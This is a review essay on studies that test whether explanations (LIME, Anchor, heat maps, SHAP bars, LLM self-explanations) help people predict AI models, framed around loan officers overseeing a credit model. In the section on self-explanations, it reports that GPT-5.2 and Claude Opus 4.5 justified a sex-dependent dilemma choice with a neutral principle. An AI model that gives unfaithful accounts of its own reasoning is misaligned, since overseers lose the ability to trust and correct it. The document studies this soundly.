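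Forcing an answer on every case matters because people can otherwise skip the hard ones, and an explanation that helps with only a few cases can then get a perfect score. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) tested 26 students and told them to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident. One task was to predict a model that guessed people's incomes from personal records. Students who had seen one Anchor rule were right every time they answered, but they answered only 43% of the time. Students who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89% of the time and were right on 68% of those answers. Counting every case, LIME users predicted roughly 61% of the outputs correctly and Anchor users 43%, which is about what students managed with no explanation.

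The case for allowing blanks is that an overseer should know when she can't predict the model. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people who often make confident but wrong predictions about a model hardly understand it. An officer who knows she can't predict the model's output on a case also has a reason to read the file more carefully. A test could instead require her to answer and then say how sure she is.

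### The experiment and its results

Hase and Bansal tested 32 trained undergraduates who had each taken a computing or statistics course. They ran the tests in person, paid participants $15 an hour, and screened them to check that they understood the procedure and their type of explanation. They dropped two people who did badly on the screening and one who finished suspiciously fast. Ten people took a second test with different data and a different explanation method. The final data had 39 tests and 2,166 responses, 1,103 in forward simulation and 1,063 in counterfactual simulation.

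Some participants worked with text, predicting whether a neural network would classify an excerpt from a film review as positive or negative. Others worked with tabular data, in this case records of people's age, education, working hours and so on, and predicted whether a network would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year. The records are much more like what a loan officer sees than the reviews are.

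Each test used one of five explanation methods. LIME listed up to five words or entries with their weights, and Anchor gave a rule. The Decision Boundary method showed a series of small edits to the input, the last of which changed the model's output. The Prototype method showed a typical case that the model treated as most similar to the input, along with the features that contributed most to the similarity. This method needs a network built to classify by similarity, so participants in the Prototype group predicted a different model than the other groups did. The Composite method combined the other four.

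In the forward test, participants first studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's output. They then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had. Next they reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. They could not look at the examples while predicting, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. An officer at work could keep her notes open, so the test may understate how much explanations could help her.

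The counterfactual test had two rounds. Participants saw an input, its true label, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They then predicted the model's output for the edited version. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original output. The edits generally replaced up to five words of a review with similar words, or changed one to three entries in a record. The output changed for half of the edited inputs, so always answering "no change" would score 50%.

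The table shows each method's simulatability gain in percentage points, with its 95% confidence interval. The left two columns group the responses by type of data, and the right two group the same responses by type of test.

| | Text | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score without explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
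| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two gains in bold are statistically significant. LIME helped with tabular data (p = .014), and prototypes helped in the counterfactual test (p = .032). The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect.

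The LIME result combines both tests, so it does not show that LIME helps with forward simulation. No method has a clear effect in the forward column, and three of the five changes are slightly negative. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them beside the input, as they could in the counterfactual test.

Even the two clear results need some caution. The table contains twenty comparisons, so at a threshold of .05 about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect. Two were significant, and neither would remain so after the usual corrections for multiple comparisons.

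One test item shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was sufficient for that output. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and people couldn't use it to predict the new output, which was negative. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct after explanations.

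Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for how well they showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite received the highest ratings on both kinds of data, yet Composite raised the prediction score on tabular data by only a third of a point.

Hase and Bansal then checked whether people predicted better after explanations they had rated highly. They estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tabular data. They found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness, but note that this does not show the two are unrelated. A provider therefore could not rely on a satisfaction survey to show that its explanations help officers predict the model.

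### What a missing effect can mean

A non-significant result may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. The table therefore doesn't establish that most explanations are ineffective. To argue that an effect is absent, researchers should decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes effects of that size.

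Suppose a bank would care about any gain or loss of 5 points or more. None of the twenty intervals in the table lies entirely between −5 and +5, so none rules out a change that the bank would care about. The interval for Anchor in the forward test runs from about −10 to +11, so the data fit a large harm about as well as a large benefit. Even the narrowest interval in the table extends 7.9 points either side of its estimate. Halsey uses a 90% interval to rule out such changes, which is somewhat narrower, but it would still extend more than 6 points either side, so even a measured change of zero could not have ruled out a gain of 5 points.

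The intervals are wide mainly because so few people took part. Hase and Bansal collected at least three full tests for each of the ten combinations of method and data, then assigned everyone else to Composite. The LIME result on tabular data rests on 179 responses from a handful of students. Answers from the same student tend to resemble each other, so fifty more of them add less information than fifty answers from new people. Giving everyone the same test items also widened the intervals, though it made the groups easier to compare.

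Experiments that are too small also tend to exaggerate the effects that reach significance, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. The LIME result had an interval of 8.83 points either side, so a gain had to measure about 9 points to count as clear. If LIME's true gain were 5 points, an experiment this precise would detect it only about one time in five, and the measured gain would then be about 9 points or more. The true benefit of LIME on tabular data may therefore be well below 11 points.

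Larger samples have not become standard since then. In the bird study by Tomczyk and colleagues, participants picked 43.4% of the true species with the team's own method and 40.4% with an older one called Grad-CAM, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .81). The team describes the study as a pilot and is running a larger one.

The uncertainty is even greater for a bank that tests one officer. If she can predict 70% of the model's outputs in the long run, her score on 32 files could easily fall between 54% and 86%. If the pass mark were 75%, whether she passed would depend heavily on which files she got.

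A real effect can also go unnoticed when predictions are marked only as right or wrong. If a credit model outputs 612 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, a guess of 610 counts as wrong, just as a guess of 200 does. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, point out that as the number of possible outputs grows, nearly all predictions are marked wrong and differences between groups disappear. They propose several kinds of partial credit. One, called Loss in Value, applies to programs that rate each possible action before choosing one. It takes the program's rating of the action it chose and subtracts its rating of the action the person predicted. If the two ratings are equal, the loss is zero.

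Partial credit for close predictions would not suit every purpose. A two-point error in predicting a credit score is tiny, but if the bank refuses everyone below 611, an error that small can lead someone to predict the wrong loan decision.

In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues used this measure with 69 people who predicted a program's moves in a game similar to noughts and crosses. Two groups saw different versions of the explanations and predicted the same 17 moves. Right-or-wrong marking showed a visible difference between the groups on one move, while Loss in Value showed differences on six. The differences probably arose because only one group saw a list of the five moves the program had rated highest on its previous turn. On three of the six moves, the game had continued much as before, and the list was a good guide to what the program would do next. On the other three, the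 game had changed direction, and people who had seen the list wrongly predicted moves from it significantly more often than the other group predicted those same moves. An average over all the moves would have combined the list's helpful and harmful effects.

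## When explanations help people predict a model, and when they do not

Hase and Bansal tested too few people to settle whether most explanation methods work. In larger experiments, explanations have raised prediction scores by more than 30 points in some settings and not at all in others. The effect seems to depend on the type of data, on how hard the model's behaviour is to describe, on whether people can still see the explanation when they answer, and on how they reason with it.

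### Practice with the model

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues tested how well 280 online workers could predict a model that answers questions about photographs. Each worker saw one question, such as what colour the umbrella is, paired with 100 photographs. Some workers predicted the model's exact answer, and others predicted only whether it would be right. In the exact-answer task, many photographs were unrelated to the question, but the model answered anyway.

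Some workers got feedback after each guess on the first 50 photographs. On the next 50, without feedback, they predicted the model's exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% for workers who had never had feedback. Their accuracy at predicting whether the model would be right was about 76%, compared with about 63% for the others. They had learned, for example, that the model usually answered "no" when asked if it was raining and that it was bad at counting people.

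Explanations did not significantly improve on this, whether workers saw them during practice, during the test or both. Some workers saw bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. Others saw one of two kinds of heat map, which mark the parts of a photograph that influenced the model. The confidence bars may have contained too little information. When a program trained on the same five numbers predicted whether the model would be right, it was correct only 61% of the time, compared with 58% for always guessing "right". The researchers also tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

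### Where a model looks and what it sees there

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), heat maps helped people predict a model's outputs in two of three online tasks. The team recruited 1,150 people and analysed answers from about 720. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new ones. Most groups also saw heat maps on the images they studied, but not on the test images. Participants could look back at the earlier examples while answering. Unlike Hase and Bansal, the team tested different people with and without explanations.

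In the first task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People who had seen heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM predicted about 82% of its outputs, and people without explanations predicted about 62%. In the second task, the model sorted leaves from two plant families that untrained people can hardly tell apart. The best heat maps raised prediction accuracy from about 75% to 85%.

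For the third task, Colin and colleagues chose kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused, to test whether explanations help people understand a model's failures, which matter most to an overseer. People without explanations predicted about 60% of the model's outputs, and none of the six heat-map methods significantly improved on that. Grad-CAM had been the most useful method for huskies but had the lowest score for foxes, about 54%.

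They suggest that a heat map shows people which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts mattered. The rule is easy to guess if the map highlights snow, but if it highlights a fox's ear, a person still doesn't know whether the model responded to the ear's shape, width or colour. To check this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions were, the less the heat maps helped. But the comparison covers only three sets of images, which also differed in other ways, so it is weak evidence for the idea.

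The idea would also help explain why tabular data has given better results. A credit model's inputs already have names, so a loan officer who sees a large negative weight beside "missed payments" knows both which input the model used and which way that input pushed the decision.

Colin and colleagues also checked whether people benefit merely from having something extra to look at. They showed one group heat maps made from the images alone, without using the model. On two tasks, this group did slightly worse than the group without explanations, and on the third it did slightly better, so the gains from the real heat maps probably came from what the maps showed about the model.

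Developers often choose explanation methods by an automatic measure of faithfulness. For heat maps, a program removes the pixels that the map marks as important and records how far the model's confidence falls. This measure did not predict which methods would help people. On the husky and leaf images, some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores. A provider that chose explanations this way could end up with ones that describe the model accurately but do little to help the officers who use them.

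### Changing an output without predicting it

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People classify only about 60% of these reviews correctly, while both models in the experiment got more than 87% right. Participants therefore could not predict the models well by giving their own opinion of each review.

The 173 participants each spent about 90 minutes on the task. For each practice review, they guessed the model's output and then edited the review to make the model less confident in it. They could watch the confidence change as they typed, and most groups also saw highlights on the words that mattered to the model. After every two practice reviews, they did the same with a test review that had no highlights. Arora and colleagues mixed practice and testing to reduce the strain on participants' memory.

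No explanation significantly improved prediction. The groups' average scores ranged from 53% to 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Explanations did not significantly help even with a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word and is often called interpretable by researchers. People who saw its weights correctly predicted 54.5% of its outputs, compared with 53.1% for people who did not see them.

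The editing task gave a different result. The other model was BERT, a neural network that processes text. Arora and colleagues trained a simple linear model to imitate it, then showed one group the 20 words with the strongest weights for each class, along with highlights based on the same weights. On the test reviews, this group's edits changed BERT's output 32% of the time, compared with 12% for people without explanations, but the group predicted BERT's outputs no better (56% against 57%).

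To predict BERT's output, a participant has to judge how all the words in a review combine, but a few strong cues may be enough to change that output. The participants had learned something true about BERT that their prediction scores did not show. In the same way, a loan officer might know that a gap in employment counts heavily against applicants, but not how the model will weigh it against a high income. She could still use what she knows to decide which files to check. A poor prediction score therefore doesn't prove that someone has learned nothing, especially when the task is so hard that nobody does well.

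### Explanations that contain the answer

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people use explanations of tabular data. They tested 335 people on three models, which classified personal incomes, types of forest and the quality of wine. Every case had five attributes, such as a wine's alcohol content and acidity. Participants practised on ten cases with feedback, then predicted the model's output for 18 cases with the explanation on screen and 18 without it. They did this twice.

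One group saw signed bars, whose length showed how much an attribute mattered and whose colour showed which of the two outputs it favoured. Another group saw importance bars, which showed how strongly each attribute supported the model's output without revealing what that output was. A third group never saw an explanation. The table gives the percentage of outputs that each group predicted correctly. Scores in bold differ significantly from the third group's.

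| | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation at any point | 68.4 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| Importance bars on screen | **80.1** | 61.7 | 65.4 |
| Importance bars removed | 73.7 | 58.6 | **69.1** |
| Signed bars on screen | **85.8** | **94.7** | **83.8** |
| Signed bars removed | 79.7 | 56.6 | 66.7 |

Signed bars helped a great deal while people could see them. On the forest data they raised the score by 37 points, but once the bars were removed, the same people did no better than those who had never seen any. They had probably been reading the answer off the bars, since the model's answer is usually blue when the blue bars are longer in total than the red ones. The forest score may have been so much higher because its explanations came from SHAP, whose values add up exactly to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. The explanations for the other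 two models came from LIME, which only approximates the output.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people who had practised with explanations kept some of the benefit after the explanations were gone. Their tables support this only weakly. Of the six scores from people tested after losing the explanation bars, only the one for importance bars on the wine task is significantly better than the score of people who never had explanations.

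On the job, an officer who can see the feature weights can normally see the model's recommendation too, so she doesn't need to predict it. The scores with the bars removed are therefore better evidence of whether she knows how the model normally behaves.

### How people reason with weights and rules

Before the main CoAX experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model. Those who saw signed bars all ended up comparing the longest bars on each side and looking at the shorter ones only if the result seemed close.

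Importance bars led to several methods, because people had to work out for themselves which output each attribute favoured. Translated to lending, they work like this:

- **Adding up.** The officer sees long bars for income and missed payments. She remembers that high income usually goes with approval and missed payments with refusal, gives each bar a direction, and decides which side is stronger.
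- **Matching on the important attributes.** She picks the two longest bars, recalls an earlier applicant with a similar income and similar missed payments, and predicts the same output.
- **Matching on the bars alone.** She notices that the model refused people when the bar for debt was longer than the bar for income. She applies this without checking how much debt the applicant has, although the importance of debt depends on the amount.
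- **Ignoring the bars.** She decides that income and debt are what generally matter, and compares applicants on those two every time.

To estimate how common these methods were in the main experiment, the team wrote each one as a small computer model with limits on memory and attention, then checked which model best matched each person's answers. When importance bars were shown, adding up was the best fit for 37% to 39% of sessions, depending on the data, and ignoring the bars was the best fit for 22% to 35%. Matching on the bars alone was the best fit for very few. People who seemed to add up predicted best. That ranking needs some caution, because a person who answers correctly for any reason will tend to fit the method that gives the most correct answers.

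*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a second experiment by the same three researchers, compared explanations based on weights with explanations based on rules. Each of the 340 participants made 40 forward predictions and 40 counterfactual changes. One neural network classified wines and another classified mushrooms, each from six attributes. Participants saw a simple approximation of the network that agreed with it on 90% of the cases. Some participants saw a set of weights, some saw a decision tree, and others saw weights on some trials and a tree on others.

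Suppose a bank's weights start an applicant at −30 points, then add 20 for each thousand euros of monthly income, subtract 40 for each missed payment, and add 5 for each year in the same job. The model lends if the total is above zero. An applicant earns €3,000, has missed one payment and has been in her job for four years. Her total is

−30 + (3 × 20) − (1 × 40) + (4 × 5) = 10

so the model lends. In interviews with 24 students, the researchers found two ways of using such weights and one way of using a tree.

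The first is approximate calculation. The officer multiplies each weight by its value and adds the results, but she rounds the numbers and drops the ones that look small. If she drops the 20 points for job length, she gets −10 and wrongly predicts a refusal. This shortcut works for clear cases but fails near the boundary.

In the second way, which the researchers call feature attribution, the officer predicts without doing arithmetic. She remembers only that income and job length count in favour and missed payments count against, and roughly how much each counts. She sees whether each value is high or low, weighs the two sides by impression, and adjusts her impressions when feedback proves her wrong.

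To predict a decision tree's output, a person starts at the top and answers the first question. Has the applicant missed more than two payments? If not, does the applicant earn more than €2,500? Each answer leads to another question until the person reaches an output. This takes little effort while the tree is on screen, but without it the person has to remember every question and threshold in order.

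The results fit this account. People given trees predicted the mushroom network correctly 78.7% of the time when they could see the tree and 63.9% when they couldn't. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference to accuracy on either task. Trees did better than weights on mushrooms when the explanation was visible (78.7% against 65.6%), while weights did better on wine when people had to rely on memory (72.3% against 63.9%). A designer who tested only one of these combinations could have concluded that trees were better or that weights were, depending on the combination.

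Whether the weights help may also depend on how people use them. Simulated participants, fitted to the real answers, correctly predicted the wine network 73.3% of the time by impression and 48.1% by calculation, which is no better than chance. For mushrooms, calculation was more accurate, at 62.7% against 52.8%. The researchers think the larger numbers in the wine data made mental arithmetic harder. These figures come from a computer model of people's reasoning, so they support a possible explanation but don't show what participants did. If the explanation is right, training officers to use the weights well might help more than changing the display.

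In the counterfactual task, participants had to change one attribute so that the network would change its output. On wine, participants given weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for those given trees. The obvious change for someone using a tree is to push a value just past one of its thresholds, but the network's own boundary may be somewhere else. So a tree that helps an officer predict the model may still mislead her about how much less debt an applicant would need. Many participants also seemed to repeat their earlier changes, which was quick but usually failed.

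Because every participant in this experiment saw explanations on some trials, the results show how the two formats compare, but not how much either helps compared with never seeing an explanation.

### The feeling of understanding

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied whether people overestimate how well they understand a model. Psychologists call a similar effect the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they know how something like a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. The study used a model that predicts the risk of loan default from seven attributes. Forty people took part while a moderator watched by video, and 107 took part online on their own.

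Participants explored a table of loan requests. SHAP values determined the colour of each cell, red if the cell's value raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. Participants could also invent applicants and see what the model predicted. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight prediction questions, and saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

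The online group's average rating rose from 4.33 before the explanations to 4.75 after them. It hardly changed when participants wrote their accounts or took the test, then fell to 3.64 when they saw their results. In the moderated group, the average fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after participants wrote their accounts, and ended at 3.73. This group spent longer on the task and may have thought harder about what they were writing.

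Participants had reason to lower their ratings. Out of eight questions, they answered an average of 2.85 correctly in the moderated group and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The explanations described individual applicants, and participants struggled to work out general rules. One participant who was thinking aloud concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, without noticing that other attributes, such as gender, also affected the prediction.

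Taking the prediction test did little by itself to correct people's confidence, so a bank that gives its officers such a test should also tell them their scores. The experiment can't show whether explanations make people more overconfident, because it had no group that saw results without explanations.

### Citing a single study

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject in a large database. Only 253 mentioned something like a user evaluation in their titles or abstracts. The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested a method with people.

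The true share is probably higher, because the search missed any paper that ran a user study without mentioning it in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had tested with users. But many of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not say how many people took part, and many simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

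Because there are so few good tests, it matters a lot which one a provider cites. A provider could use the forest data in the CoAX experiment to report that signed bars raised people's prediction scores by 37 points. A critic could reply that, without the bars, the same people scored one point lower than people who had never seen the bars. Both would be right, but neither figure would prove whether people understand models in general.

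Participants may also differ from the people who will oversee the model. The CoAX study excluded 165 people who failed questions about how to read the display, and the rules-and-weights study excluded 300, nearly as many as it kept. The results describe people who could already read the explanations, and some of a bank's officers might not pass the same screening. The models also had only five or six attributes, while a real credit model may use dozens.

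A provider could reasonably cite such a study as a reason to try a particular kind of explanation. But to show that its own explanations had taught loan officers something about its credit model, the provider would have to test how well those officers predict the model on real files with the feature weights hidden. It would also have to compare them with colleagues who had used the model for just as long without seeing the weights.

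## Counterfactual simulation and language models that explain themselves

A bank that uses a language model to review loan applications can ask the model to write down its reasons. This self-explanation usually states the recommendation too, so an officer who has read it could predict the model's output for the same application just by repeating it. Researchers therefore change the application and ask for a prediction about the new version. For example, if the model wrote that it refused an applicant because of two missed payments, the officer would expect it to approve a similar applicant who had always paid on time.

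### From the explained question to a related one

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply counterfactual simulation to free-text explanations. Earlier tests of such explanations asked about the same input that the explanation described. Chen and colleagues objected that the explanation could leak the answer, and that reading an explanation of every output is tedious. An explanation is more useful if it tells people about other cases.

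In one of their examples, a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. People would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If it does, the explanation helped people predict the model's answer, even though the explanation is false. A sensible explanation can also mislead. GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. Readers would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

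Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related yes-or-no questions for each explanation. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question. They had to follow the explanation wherever it applied, but could fill gaps with common sense. For instance, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model would say pigs can use them, since pigs are omnivores. The researchers dropped any question for which the explanation implied no answer, and calculated precision from the rest:

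precision = (inferred answers that match the model's) / (questions for which people could infer an answer)

On these questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4's. Chain of thought was not clearly better than post hoc explanation. People also rated how plausible each explanation was. Their ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02), although raters agreed with one another moderately well (about 0.38). Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to produce explanations people like may not make the models easier to predict.

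A precision of 80% is hard to interpret because the experiment did not test how well people could predict without the explanation. Someone who saw only GPT-4's answer about the BLT might have predicted many of the related answers just as well. Precision also excludes the questions that people couldn't answer from the explanation. They could infer an answer to only about 59% of the questions, and an officer at work can't skip the rest.

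### Which changes make a fair test

The result also depends on how researchers change the input. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) criticised how earlier tests did this and designed their own to avoid the same mistakes.

Most earlier tests varied one factor at a time, which can miss how a model combines factors. A credit model might approve an applicant with a missed payment if her income is high but reject her if it is low. An explanation that mentioned only the missed payment could still pass a test that changed only that factor.

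Other changes are unnatural, because some tests insert random words and others let a language model edit the input freely. When Mayne and colleagues tried one earlier method on breast cancer patients' records, it produced medically inconsistent cases. An equivalent case in lending would be a 22-year-old applicant who has spent thirty years in the same job. The model's output for such an applicant reveals little about how it treats real applicants.

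If the new input is too far from the old one, the test measures knowledge of the world. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. A person then has to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. This requires knowing what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which is not in the explanation. An officer would have the same difficulty if the model's explanation were that one applicant's rent was high for Lyon and the next test case were an applicant in Madrid.

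Mayne and colleagues avoided these problems by taking both inputs from real data. They started with one record and looked for another in the same dataset that differed from it in at most two attributes. The two cases were therefore realistic and similar, but could differ in two attributes instead of one. This method works well for tables such as loan records, but for free text, researchers still have to write the changes or have a language model write them.

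### Normalised simulatability gain

The simulatability gain has a drawback when people or models already predict well. Someone who starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points, however good the explanations are. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so

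NSG = (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30

In other words, the explanations removed 30% of the errors. An NSG of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no benefit. If the explanations misled people and accuracy fell from 70% to 64%, the NSG would be −0.20.

A rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% and a rise from 90% to 93% both give an NSG of 0.30. For a bank these are different results, because the first means 90 more correct answers in 1,000 predictions and the second means 30. The measure also becomes unstable when the starting accuracy is very high. A rise from 98% to 99% gives an NSG of 0.50, although only one more prediction in a hundred is correct. Providers should therefore report the starting and final accuracies with any NSG.

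### Results with models as predictors

Mayne and colleagues developed the measure because an older test of self-explanations had stopped working. In that test, researchers added a cue to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If the cue changed the model's answer but was missing from the explanation, they counted the explanation as unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues say that such cues no longer affect the strongest models as they did older ones, and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

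For the new test, the team took 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The models had to decide, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would leave or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One dataset contained moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups. They tested the explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors.

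Five other language models made the predictions. Each saw the original case, the tested model's answer and the changed case, and predicted the tested model's answer to the changed case, once with the explanation and once without. No people made predictions, although the team wrote in its summary that the measure shows whether self-explanations "help people predict" a model.

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. The NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, or raw gains of 4 to 11 points. It varied even more between datasets, from 6% for the moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Part of the remaining error was unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. For two of the models, the team estimated that this inconsistency capped the NSG at 78% and 91%. Their actual scores were about 35%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

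A further experiment tested whether the benefit came from the model's knowledge of itself. The team replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations were slightly better in all five model families tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemma 3. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. For Gemma 3, it was 35.0% and 33.2%. The difference is statistically clear, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But explanations from a model with no access to the decision still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

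Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar with questions about short passages of text. When a predictor read a Llama model's chain of thought, its accuracy at predicting that model's answers to new questions about the same passage rose by 24 points. When it used the same chain of thought to predict two other models, its accuracy still rose by an average of 18 points. They conclude that most of the benefit came from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

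A loan explanation could work the same way. If it summarised the applicant's finances well, it would help an officer predict any competent credit model. But she might learn very little from it about what distinguishes the model she is using, such as a tendency to undervalue freelance income.

In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was highest for the smallest models and between 6% and 8% for most of the strongest. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove straight on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

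This kind of failure matters for the oversight of fundamental rights because the explanation gave a neutral principle for a choice that changed with the victims' sex. However, it was not typical of the data as a whole. For the income predictions, misleading explanations were more common when the changed case differed in education or occupation, but not when it differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, and were not hiding a social bias. They also warn that the NSG is an average, which may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case, and that the models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

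The benefit may not extend to other kinds of task. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five predictors read transcripts of a model's behaviour and predicted how changes to the input would affect that behaviour. Ordinary explanations from two Qwen models did not help them. Explanations from versions of the models with extra training helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that the tasks may explain why its result differs from Mayne and colleagues'.

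### The same test with people

In another paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth tested 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models a great deal. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question, a "robot's" (GPT-4's) answer and a follow-up question. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasoning. In a second phase, they did this again but also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

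Hong and Roth used seven kinds of follow-up questions. Three kinds were written by three different language models, and the other four were made by controlled edits to the original question. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's answers that people predicted correctly, with 100 questions of each kind.

| Kind of follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
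| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| An assumption reversed ("If there were no king of France but a president instead...") | 36 | 40 |
| Facts added ("Given that this animal is a large wild tiger...") | 76 | 82 |
| A word replaced ("car" becomes "sports car") | 76 | 80 |
| A quantity changed ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82 | 84 |
| **Overall** | **61.4** | **63.4** |

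Accuracy depended far more on how the question was changed than on the explanation. Without explanations, it ranged from 36% to 82%, so a tester could produce almost any score in that range by choosing the questions. Explanations added 2 points overall, an NSG of about 5%. That is less than half the lowest NSG for the 18 models, though the tasks were too different for a strict comparison.

The gain amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If all the predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +7 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. A paired analysis might be more precise, because people answered the same questions in both phases, but the gain would then be significant only if no more than about 50 predictions had changed, for example 32 from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Even this would overstate the evidence,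 because the 700 predictions came from 28 people and answers from one person tend to be alike. Practice may also have contributed, because the explanations always came second. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample was small for detecting small effects.

Confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. A rise this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, though some of it could come from practice. By the end, people were highly confident but still got more than a third of the predictions wrong.

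The participants' written reasons suggest when explanations help. People predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion that GPT-4 applied again in the follow-up. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would not say lunch was guaranteed for most students. Explanations were less useful when the follow-up changed a condition they did not discuss. In one, GPT-4 wrote that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 "if all conditions align". When the follow-up changed the conditions, a participant could not tell how GPT-4 would answer.

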